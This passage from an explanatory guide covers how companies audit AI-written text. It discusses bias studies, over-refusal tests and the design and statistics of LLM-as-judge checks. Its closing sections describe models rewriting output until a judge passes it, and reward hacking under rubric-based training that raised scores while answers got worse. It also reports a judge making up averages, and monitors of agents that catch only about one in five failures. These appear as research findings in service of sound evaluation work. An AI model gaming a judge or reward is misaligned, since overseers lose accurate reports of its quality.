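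Wan and colleagues also conclude that the models amplified the bias in sentences they invented, but their figures for ChatGPT don't establish this. ChatGPT's invented sentences about women were less agentic than the full letters. But the test of whether its invented sentences about men were more agentic gave a p-value of 1.00, which implies that they were less agentic too.

Newer evidence on gender bias is mixed. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) analyzed essays that a model wrote from people's biographies, with 400 essays for each gender and prompt. Under a neutral prompt, the average share of agentic sentences was 61.0% in essays about men and 59.1% in essays about women, a gap that chance could easily explain. Under a deliberately biased prompt, the shares were 63.1% and 28.8%. A company should therefore audit the prompts its employees actually use, since these can affect the output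 far more than the model's default behavior does. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found no broad gender difference in agentic or communal words in German résumés written by models.

The direction of a bias can reverse from one model to another. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on screening job applicants, with more than 24,000 paired postings per model. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points. An OpenAI model from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no significant gap. These models were making hiring decisions, not writing letters, but the result is a good reason to repeat an audit whenever the model changes.

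Human writing is an imperfect baseline for judging bias in model outputs. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) found gender bias in the use of agentic language in human-written biographies and professor reviews. A model that matched the level of bias in these texts would still fail a test of equal treatment.

### Emails, slogans and advertisements

A judge model can help with group comparisons if it sees both texts. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, asked 13 models for pairs of persuasive messages, such as one asking a "female coworker" to swap shifts and one asking a "male coworker". GPT-4o compared each pair on 19 qualities, with scores from −3 to 3. It judged every pair twice, in opposite orders:

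score = (result in the first order − result in the reverse order) / 2

If GPT-4o gives +2 and then −2, it has picked the same text both times, and the score is 2. If it gives +2 both times, it has picked whichever text came first, and the score is 0.

All 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrote to women and men in stereotypically different ways. Messages to women were warmer, more polite and more emotional than messages to men, which were more direct and relied more on logic. One model told a brother that learning a language would be a "game-changer" for their careers, and told a sister that it would be "quality time".

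GPT-4o's judgments might have depended on the words "man" and "woman" rather than the style, so the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones. They got almost the same pattern of results (a rank correlation of about 0.99). A second judge model and human annotators also broadly confirmed the differences. These checks used texts from only one model, Llama 3.3, but they were useful because judges can be biased themselves. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that changing an advertiser's identity or the language could change GPT-4o's verdict on whether an advertisement matched a search.

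In *Towards Equitable AI*, Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025) had ChatGPT write 1,700 marketing slogans for a savings product, 100 for each of 17 target groups, including "any individual" as the baseline. A slogan for men was "Savings made easy, man-style!", and one for women began "Savings made beautiful". The researchers counted words from four lists covering empowerment, finance, product benefits and personalisation. Slogans for women, younger people, and people with low incomes or less education differed most from the baseline. Some words are on two lists ("support" counts as both empowerment and a benefit), so the themes are less separate than they look.

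The prompts asked for slogans aimed at each group, so the slogans were meant to differ somewhat. A slogan for married people that mentions marriage isn't unfair. It would be more worrying if the slogans for men included the interest rate and those for women offered only encouragement, because women would then have less information to decide with. An auditor can check for this by counting the facts in each group's slogans.

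Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, measured how forcefully GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large wrote climate messages for different groups. The index has three parts:

index = (H − L) / (H + L) + (C − D) / (C + D) + 0.1 × I

H and L count verbs that convey high and low agency, C counts words of certainty such as "must", D counts hedges such as "might", and I counts commands. A message with three high-agency verbs, one low-agency verb, two certain words, two hedges and two commands scores 0.5 + 0 + 0.2, or 0.7. Changing one "must" to "might" lowers the score to 0.2, so the index is not very informative for one short message and is more useful as an average over many. Messages for men were more assertive, and the gap grew when the prompts added a theme and a region.

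Islam also compares single words with an odds ratio. In the paper's example, "driven" makes up 25 of 500 adjectives in messages to men and 10 of 600 in messages to women. Adding 1 to each count, to avoid dividing by zero, gives (26/476) / (11/591), or 2.93. The paper's figure of 2.47 is an arithmetic mistake.

*Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* (2022) used a composite measure of bias both to choose job advertisements for retraining GPT-3 and to evaluate the results. Using the same measure for both could exaggerate the improvement, and the paper recommends checking the results against independent measures. Some of the advertisements were useless, including ones that copied the instruction to avoid bias.

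*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models acting as recruiters. Their scores out of 10 for women were 0.82 points lower when the job advertisement used agentic rather than communal words. Scores for men were 0.26 points lower, which could be chance. Because both scores fell, the gender effect is closer to the difference between the two drops, 0.56 points.

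### Product descriptions

Comparing groups without holding everything else constant can mislead. In *A Use-Case Specific Dataset for Measuring Dimensions of Responsible Performance*, Sagae, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied one application, writing product descriptions for an online shop. The researchers, who work for Amazon's cloud business, searched Amazon's website for phrases such as "adorable products for Women people" and collected 7,047 rows of product data covering 13 identity groups and a range of product categories. Llama 3.2 11B then described each product in at most 125 words.

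A classifier scored each description for toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers compared groups by dividing the highest group average by the lowest, a ratio they call cohort disparity. Among product categories, sexual wellness had the highest average toxicity and appliances the lowest, with a ratio of almost 22. However, the average toxicity of all descriptions was only 0.0024. The classifier also scores sexual terms as toxic, even though accurate descriptions of sexual wellness products need them.

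Descriptions of women's products were significantly more sexually explicit, although their overall toxicity was near the middle. The model may not have caused this. A search for women's products returns different items from a search for products for Muslim or Latino customers, and the sellers' own descriptions of women's products were also more explicit. A fairer test would use the same product, such as a grey raincoat, and change only the customer named in the prompt. The shop could also compare the model's description with the seller's to see whether the model added anything sexual.

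### What a panel of judges can catch

*BEATS* (Abhishek, Erickson and Bandopadhyay, 2025) used model judges to look for bias in one response at a time. Five models from 2024 answered 901 questions designed to reveal bias about age, gender, race, religion and other subjects. Three of the five, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then scored every response on 29 measures of bias, fairness, ethics and factual accuracy.

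The judges found bias in an average of 37.65% of their 2,703 verdicts per model (three judges for each of 901 responses), which isn't quite the same as the share of biased responses. The questions were designed to provoke bias, so the figure is a poor guide to how often office text is biased. GPT-4o, one of the judges, gave near-perfect marks for avoiding bias in the office-task study, whose tasks did little to provoke it.

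This method can catch bias that is visible in the output itself, such as a claim that older employees struggle with technology. Stereotypes were the most common type of bias the judges recorded, at 31.1%, while gender bias was at 4.6%. The low figure for gender doesn't show that the models would treat men and women equally when writing reference letters.

The judges also scored each response from 1 to 10 for "demographic parity". In statistics, this usually means that different groups receive a favourable result equally often, for example if 70% of letters for men and 70% of letters for women mentioned leadership. A rate like this can't be measured from a single letter. A judge can assess whether a response that discusses several groups treats them alike, but for other responses the score is a guess about how the model would treat someone else.

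The three judges differed significantly in how much bias they found and how severe they rated it. Abhishek and colleagues had not yet compared the judges with people but planned to do so.

### Requests from opposite sides

Political slant can be just as hard to see in a single text. If a customer asks for a speech in favour of a higher minimum wage, the speech should be one-sided. To detect slant, a grader also has to request a speech against the increase and compare how well each is argued.

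Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test of this kind from November 2025. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics, and covered essays, stories, jokes and analysis as well as arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair on three criteria. Even-handedness means that both responses are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. The other two are whether responses acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses. The report's text gives these results:

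| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | not stated | not stated |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | not stated | not stated |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic corrected Sonnet 4.5's figure for opposing views from 28% to 35% eleven days after publication.

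On a smaller sample, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of verdicts about even-handedness and with Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders in a similar test agreed with one another 85% of the time. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, which is high because most pairs passed. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs, close to the average in the table, they would agree on 82% by chance, and 92% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.56. Anthropic does not report how often the model graders agreed with people.

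OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a valid reason. Scores run from 0 (no bias) to 1.

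OpenAI gives worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Even OpenAI's own reference answers, written as examples of objectivity, didn't score 0. OpenAI used those answers to check the grader while developing it, but published no figure for how well the grader agrees with people.

Charged liberal questions led to more bias than charged conservative ones. This may be partly because the questions differ in content. On immigration, one liberal question is why America funds "racist border militarization" while children die, and one conservative question is why it doesn't use the military. Good answers would need different facts, so the comparison is less controlled than one that changes only a name.

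OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show political bias. OpenAI acknowledges that most people aren't asking about politics. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, the same estimate would mean bias in up to 1% of political responses.

### Who decides what is neutral

Each company defined good behaviour, trained its models towards that definition and used its own model as the main grader. OpenAI tested only its own models. Anthropic included competitors and published its prompts, but it gave Claude a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) to be even-handed and gave GPT-5 and Gemini none. Anthropic's grader scored Gemini and Grok slightly above Claude, which is some evidence against simple favouritism. However, graders from different companies can give identical scores using a definition of good behaviour that many users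 would reject.

Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias. Its measure of even-handedness rewards giving both sides evidence of similar strength, so accurate answers could score badly on a question where the research clearly favours one side. Anthropic asks Claude to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, but someone still has to decide which questions lack consensus.

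Users' judgments are another possible standard. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. When the models were prompted to be more neutral, more users trusted their answers. This is evidence of how people receive the text, but an answer can gain trust by leaving out an unwelcome fact. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argues that the details of OpenAI's test don't match its talk of objectivity. Several of the five faults do concern how the model behaves towards the user, and a response could avoid all five and still get the facts wrong.

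A company grading its own model's text has to choose a standard. For a public briefing, it might require the main arguments on each side. For a campaign speech, it might require accurate facts and require the model to write for the other side just as readily.

### Content the model withheld

Suppose a customer complains to Harrow Freight that a badly loaded pallet fell and broke a warehouse worker's wrist. A model's summary of the complaint mentions only "a problem with a delivery". The summary reads well, and nothing in it shows that an injury is missing. A judge needs the complaint or a list of required facts to score "censorship", as with any omission.

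An outright refusal is easier to see than an omission. Over-refusal tests, such as the public OR-Bench, give a model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and count how many it refuses. A test for office use might include a request for a staff notice explaining how invoice fraud works. The tester should include harmful requests too, because a model that never refuses anything gets a perfect score on the harmless ones. Suppose model A refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and 30 of 100 harmless ones, while model B refuses 75 of the harmful requests and 2 of the harmless ones. Model B would then rank higher on a censorship score but lower on a harm score.

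An average refusal rate can also hide slant. A model that refuses 5% of political requests might refuse 5% from each side, or 10% from one side and none from the other. Paired prompts can distinguish these cases if the grader reports each side's rate. They can also reveal less obvious withholding, such as when a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the opposite one.

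Whether a refusal counts as a fault depends on the policy. Pauli and colleagues dropped GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 from a test of political arguments aimed at men or women because they refused so often. Anthropic says it has trained Claude not to produce political propaganda or ideological targeting strategies, which may explain some of Claude's refusals. In another test, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 35% of requests for a persuasive message that gave a false reason, such as pretending to want to spend time with a friend. Those refusals would lose points under a censorship criterion but might gain them under an honesty criterion.

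The same conflict can arise within one summary. If Harrow Freight's policy protects the injured worker's privacy, the model should leave out the worker's name but keep the broken wrist. A single mark for "no excessive withholding" would not distinguish leaving out the name from leaving out the injury. A better criterion is whether the summary leaves out anything that the reader needs and the policy allows it to include.

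## Testing a judge and reading its scores

Harrow Freight can use its judge to check whether a summary leaves out an injury, but it doesn't yet know how often the judge would detect the omission. To find out, it has to give the judge texts whose faults the company already knows and count the judge's mistakes.

### Building the test

The company should start with one fault, described precisely enough that two people would both recognise it. "The summary leaves out an injury that the complaint reports" is precise enough, while "inaccurate" is too vague. The longer description also shows that the judge must be given the complaint.

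Next, at least two experts label the same sample of real summaries without conferring. If they often disagree, as experts did about harmful advice, the company has to fix the definition before it tests any judge. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research showing that when people are unsure how to label texts, a judge's correlation with their labels can look higher than it should. The company should therefore report the experts' agreement with one another alongside every figure for the judge.

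A sample of real texts seldom contains enough faults to measure recall. If 2% of summaries are faulty, the experts would have to read about 1,500 to find 30. It is much quicker to put errors into sound summaries. For the complaint about the broken wrist, Harrow Freight might use these:

| Kind of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 14 pallets instead of 15 | 51 pallets | 1,500 pallets |
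| Omission | Leaves out the date of the accident | Says a worker was hurt but not how badly | Leaves out the injury |
| Invention | "The driver apologised" | "The driver admitted fault" | "The customer has withdrawn the complaint" |

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI reviewers by planting errors in scientific papers, using a design that a company could adopt. Each paper appears in one clean copy, which reveals false alarms, and three faulty copies. Each faulty copy contains four errors: one general, one mathematical, one numerical and one in a citation. Across the three faulty copies, each kind of error appears once at each of three severities. Putting all 12 errors into one copy would require fewer reviews, but few real papers contain that many.

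Seeded errors should resemble ones that people make. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), financial experts wrote down common errors from real documents, and a model then inserted similar ones, such as conflicting clauses and wrong legal references in contracts, or bad calculations and wrong units in research reports. Even so, a judge's recall on seeded errors may not carry over to natural ones, so a company should also test the judge on any real mistakes it has caught.

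People also need to check the seeded texts, because if an error wasn't inserted as intended, the judge is marked wrong for missing a fault that isn't there. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) had a model insert violations into 16 records of AI agents at work, and a human reviewer had to change 14 of them.

The company can then calculate recall for each kind of error, since an overall figure can hide a weakness. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), the judges found most of the false findings that researchers had inserted into radiology reports, but they undercounted missing findings whenever a report had more than one. On another set of reports, most judges counted too many errors when experts had marked fewer than six and too few when experts had marked more. An error count from such a judge therefore depends partly on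 how many errors the judge usually counts.

The last steps are to vary the wording and layout of the test texts, and to repeat all the tests after any change to the judge model, its prompt, the rubric or the model that writes the texts.

### What thirty errors can prove

Suppose the judge finds all 30 seeded errors. A judge that misses 10% of such errors would still find all 30 with probability 0.9^30, or about 4%. By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore rules out only miss rates above about 10%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of errors, so ruling out miss rates above 1% would require the judge to find all of about 300 errors.

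The test gives much weaker evidence about each kind of error. If the 30 errors cover six kinds, with five of each, a judge that catches them all could still miss up to 45% of any one kind. Similarly, a judge that wrongly flags none of 15 clean texts could still have a false positive rate of 18%. At that rate, a company that checks a few thousand emails a month would get hundreds of false alarms.

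### Changes that should not affect the mark

Dev and colleagues at the research organisation RAND wrote software that generates variations of a text and checks whether a judge responds correctly. Some variations change the spacing, wording or length but keep the meaning, so the score should stay the same. Others rewrite the text to break the rubric, so the score should change. The software also submits identical copies to measure how much a judge's scores vary for the same text.

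They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. For each of three public tests they used ten texts: school essays marked from 1 to 6, and two sets of replies to dangerous requests (HarmBench and FORTRESS) that mostly need a yes or no. The table gives the share of marks that matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges:

| Change to the text | School essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
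|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copies) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Spacing or indentation, three versions | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Rewritten so that the verdict should change | not tested | 63% | 50% |

The bottom row is the most worrying because it concerns faults rather than style. On FORTRESS, half the verdicts were wrong after the reply changed sides.

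Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting disturb judges more than changes in meaning or wording do. Their figures support this only for HarmBench. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing disturbed the judges more than changes in spacing did. On the essays, the judges rarely gave the expected mark even to identical copies, so most of the apparent effect of formatting there may be ordinary variation. Tests like this need identical copies, because the other results are hard to interpret without them. The percentages also count matches with an expected mark, so a judge that gave the same wrong mark every time would also get a low percentage. The essay marks were often only one point off.

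None of the four judges was reliable on every test. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest, did best on both sets of dangerous requests, and Gemini did best on the essays. But ten texts are too few to rank the judges, because a score of 5 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. The results justify trying a cheap judge before paying for an expensive one, but they don't show that the cheap one is better.

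A single accuracy figure isn't enough to evaluate a judge. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both judged 81% of the AI agent records correctly, but Opus missed 5 of 16 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of 16 good records, while Gemini missed 2 violations and wrongly flagged 4 good records. Opus replaced Sonnet 4.5, whose written reasoning often contradicted its score. A company can check for that problem by reading a few dozen explanations alongside the scores.

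Repeated runs are useful only if they are separate. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models mark explanations of how risky different kinds of merchant are for a payment network. They describe ten independent runs for each judge and text, but in the printed prompt they tell the judge to do all ten runs itself and report the average and spread. A model can make up such numbers. In one published example, the five marks average 9.22, but the judge gave the total as 9.02. It is safer to send ten separate requests and use a program for the arithmetic.

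The same study compared the judges with 26 payments experts, who gave scores about half a point lower on a ten-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored their own explanations more than 0.7 points higher than the other judges did, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored theirs about 0.3 points lower. Hiding the writer's name reduced these gaps by only a quarter, so it is not enough to make a model a fair judge of its own work.

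### From flags to the true fault rate

Once a company knows its judge's recall and false positive rate, it can interpret the flags. Suppose a judge with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate checks 1,000 texts, of which 20 are faulty:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 texts, 20 are faulty. The judge flags 65 texts, but only 16 of those are faulty, about one in four, because sound texts outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1. It misses the other four faulty texts.

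The flag rate of 6.5% is also more than three times the true fault rate of 2%. The company can correct for this, because the flags come from two sources:

flag rate = fault rate × recall + (1 − fault rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the fault rate gives:

fault rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Here that is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the formula in this form. It comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They also show that the raw flag rate can be too high or too low. For this judge, it is too high when fewer than 20% of texts are faulty and too low when more are. If half the texts were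 faulty, the judge would flag only 42.5%.

The corrected figure is still an estimate, and Lee and colleagues give a formula for its uncertainty. Without their adjustments for small samples, and rewritten for faults, it is:

standard error = √[ F(1 − F)/n + (1 − θ)² × P(1 − P)/s + θ² × R(1 − R)/e ] / (R − P)

F is the flag rate, n the number of texts checked, θ the estimated fault rate, P the false positive rate and R the recall. The company measured P on s sound texts and R on e faulty ones. With 100 of each, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the fault rate estimated at 2% could be anywhere from 0 to 8%. Labelling 1,000 sound texts instead of 100 would narrow the range to between 0 and about 5%. Labelling more faulty texts would hardly help, because R has little effect on the estimate when faults are rare. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten texts of each kind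 first, then using the results to decide where further labels would help most.

The correction estimates how many texts are faulty but doesn't show which ones. Someone still has to read the 65 flagged texts to find the 16 that are faulty.

### What breaks the correction

The formula works only if the expert labels are right, the judge flags faulty texts more often than sound ones, and its error rates are the same on the new texts as in the test. When faults are rare, a small change in the false positive rate is enough to make the estimate badly wrong. If the false positive rate on the new texts is 6% instead of 5%, the same 65 flags give an estimate of 0.7% faulty texts. At 4%, the estimate is 3.3%, and at 7% it is negative.

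A judge that barely distinguishes faulty from sound texts makes this worse, because the formula divides by recall minus the false positive rate, which is small for such a judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting this difference, called Youden's J, before relying on a corrected figure. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that flags at random, and 0.75 for the judge above.

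Fiedler also found that J can depend heavily on which model wrote the text. When Mistral Large judged two small models' answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for Gemma 3, hardly better than chance. On maths questions, the values were much closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. In the harder subject, a comparison that used one set of error rates for both models ranked the wrong model higher, and its margin of error seemed to rule out a mistake.

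This matters for any company that tests its judge on one model's emails and then uses it to choose between two models. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of texts changes if the judge's verdict depends only on whether a text is correct. Fiedler's results show that this condition can fail badly, so the company should label a sample from each model. It can also use those labels with PPI++, which starts from the fault rate that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the rest. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ held up much better than the correction when the judge was weak. However, according to Lee and colleagues, methods of this kind can become biased when the labelled sample differs from the texts the company wants to know about.

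Researchers sometimes have to rely on an assumption they can't check, and more papers should say so openly when they do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a model to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. In a labelled sample, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of the 94 others. The paper then uses these error rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human reviewers, although the labelled sample had no such pairs. It describes this step as plausible but untested.

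### When human labels are not enough

All these calculations treat the experts' labels as correct. Chehbouni and colleagues object that researchers have mostly shown that judge models agree with people, without showing that the people measured the right thing. They distinguish reliability (getting similar results each time) from validity (measuring the intended quality). A judge that always rewards long emails is reliable, but its marks aren't a valid measure of accuracy.

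One example is SummEval, a set of human-marked news summaries that many researchers use to test judges. The markers saw five summaries together and rated fluency from 1 to 5, based on whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Later studies gave judge models other definitions of fluency, or none, and scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One prompt mentioned "disfluency", a term for interrupted speech. If the judge and the markers answered different questions, their agreement is hard to interpret.

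Chehbouni and colleagues also warn that judges mix up criteria, so a score for one quality partly measures another. This could explain why the accuracy and usefulness scores matched so closely in the office study. A judge's explanation may sound sensible even when the score is wrong, which makes the method look more trustworthy than it is.

Later work answers parts of the critique. Dev and colleagues cite it as a reason for their stress tests, which mostly measure reliability. The correction formula deals with a judge's known errors, but Lee and colleagues assume that human disagreement is absent or already settled. Rao and Callison-Burch concede that consistent software can't establish validity. The critique therefore applies most strongly to criteria such as "ethical responsibility", where people haven't agreed on what to measure, and much less to questions whose answers anyone can look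 up, such as whether the price in an email matches the price list.

### Judge scores and sales

A company can also check whether the marks predict something it cares about. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, did this for a Chinese matchmaking service that sells subscriptions to parents who want to find partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 marked 60 sales conversations on seven criteria from 1 to 5. Human agents had conducted them all, and payment records showed that 25 had ended in a sale. The table gives each criterion's rank correlation with a sale:

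| Criterion | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Product accuracy | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.14 |
| Remembering the conversation | 0.02 |
| Weighted total | 0.27 |

Only the top two criteria remained significant after correction for the number of criteria. The total predicted sales less well than either, because it included marks that had little to do with sales. Putting 40% of the weight on pacing and none on memory raised the total's correlation with sales to 0.35. When the researchers chose weights on part of the data and tested them on the rest, the correlation averaged 0.29 but varied greatly between parts, so the improvement may not hold on new data.

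The result for accuracy doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant. With 60 conversations, the true correlation could plausibly be between −0.1 and 0.4. A false statement about the product might also help close a sale. In a separate set of successful conversations, half showed a loss of trust after the purchase, and 43% mentioned a refund. Refunds, complaints and corrections would be better outcomes to test accuracy or ethics scores against.

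Chen and colleagues say that their findings concern the choice of criteria, not the judge's marking. The study doesn't establish this, because no human marked the conversations. The memory marks might have failed to predict sales because Claude judged memory badly. The researchers are more cautious about cause and effect, noting that a customer who already wants to buy makes the agent's pacing look good, so training agents to get higher marks for pacing might not sell anything.

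Their pilot study shows how easily such a comparison can mislead. Among its 14 conversations, those without a sale had the higher average score. But human agents made every sale, and the judge scored the AI's conversations slightly higher, so comparing conversations with and without a sale mostly meant comparing human agents with the AI. The pattern disappeared when the researchers looked only at human agents.

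### Panels of judges

Using several judges seems an obvious way to reduce errors, and it would work well if each judge made different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), they often made the same ones. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. The paper converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

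independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges gave 3.5 independent votes, and that using different model families or prompt styles didn't remove the shared errors. It also warns that counting 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of texts as 1,000 separate observations can make a difference look significant when it isn't.

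Panels have improved little on single judges in direct tests. Rao and Callison-Burch combined Gemini 3 Flash with two weaker models by majority vote, and the panel gave the right label 57.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Gemini alone. Asking Gemini several times added at most 1.1 points, and asking GPT-5.4-nano several times lowered its accuracy. In Dev and colleagues' test on agent records, the best panel of three only matched the best single judge. A company will probably gain more from finding its best judge than from adding others. Disagreement within a panel can still help a company decide which texts a person should read.

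### References and "cannot assess"

Much better evidence, including Krumdick and colleagues' finance test, supports giving the judge a verified reference, but the company has to keep its references current.

When no reference contains the answer, the judge should be able to abstain, as Rao and Callison-Burch's software allows. Their experiments with different settings don't isolate how much this option helps, so the case for it rests mainly on common sense. Harrow Freight could test it by giving the judge 50 claims that the supplied documents settle and 50 that they don't. A good judge would give verdicts on the first group and abstain on the second. The test needs the first group because a judge that abstained on every claim would make no errors but would be useless.

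### Reading what the judge passed

Many companies have people review only the flagged texts. This reveals false alarms but gives almost no information about missed faults. Here are two situations in which a judge with a 5% false positive rate checks 1,000 texts:

| | Few faults, good judge | Many faults, poor judge |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty texts | 20 | 100 |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| Flags | 65 | 65 |
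| Correct flags | 16 | 20 |
| Faulty texts that pass | 4 | 80 |

The flagged texts would look nearly the same in both cases. But a random sample of 100 of the 935 texts that passed would usually contain no faults in the first case and about nine in the second.

The second column is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a recall of about 20% for a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions, and argues that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge gives no information about the true fault rate unless people have independently checked some texts. The recall figure is based on patterns of failure, not single messages, so it isn't an exact estimate of how many faulty messages the judge would miss.

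Random checks are slow to reveal rare faults. In the first column, a sample of 100 would contain none of the four missed texts about 64% of the time. Harrow Freight can pool its samples over several months, as long as the judge and the writing model haven't changed. It can also read more of the texts that could do serious damage.

### Writing for the judge

A judge's error rates also change when someone writes to get past it. Suppose Harrow Freight's model rewrites each rejected email until the judge accepts it, changing the style but not the false price. A judge with 80% recall lets the email through 20% of the time on the first attempt. If the verdicts were independent, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts would be 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Verdicts on similar emails aren't independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, but the company would still be selecting for errors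 that its judge misses.

Training a model on the scores can have the same effect on a larger scale. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical model that was rewarded for answers that met the points in a rubric. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared its answers with those of the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

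The rubric rewarded answers for including listed items, and the model could include more of them while becoming less precise, less relevant and more long-winded. The judge that gave the rewards was strong, so its mistakes are not the main explanation. The comparison without a rubric also relied on model judges, so it doesn't prove that patients would be worse off. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model trained for clinical consultations. Coverage of the listed items rose by five points, while appropriateness, which the training score didn't reward, fell by 28.

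Revising instructions to raise a judge's score can also bring real improvement. Rao and Callison-Burch had a small model write reviews of scientific papers, then used scores from Gemini 3 Flash to improve the model's instructions. One revision raised the Gemini score from 0.47 to 0.85. GPT-5.4-mini, which hadn't guided the revision, scored new reviews written under the old and new instructions. Its score rose from 0.58 to 0.74, less than half the gain in Gemini's score.

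*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this kind of comparison as a warning system. Every 20 steps of training, the judge that gives the rewards and a stronger judge from another model family mark the same answers. If one judge is more generous, its marks will be higher throughout, but generosity alone can't make one set of marks rise while the other falls. Harrow Freight could do the same each month with a sample of finished emails, and have a person read those where the gap between the two judges' marks has grown most.
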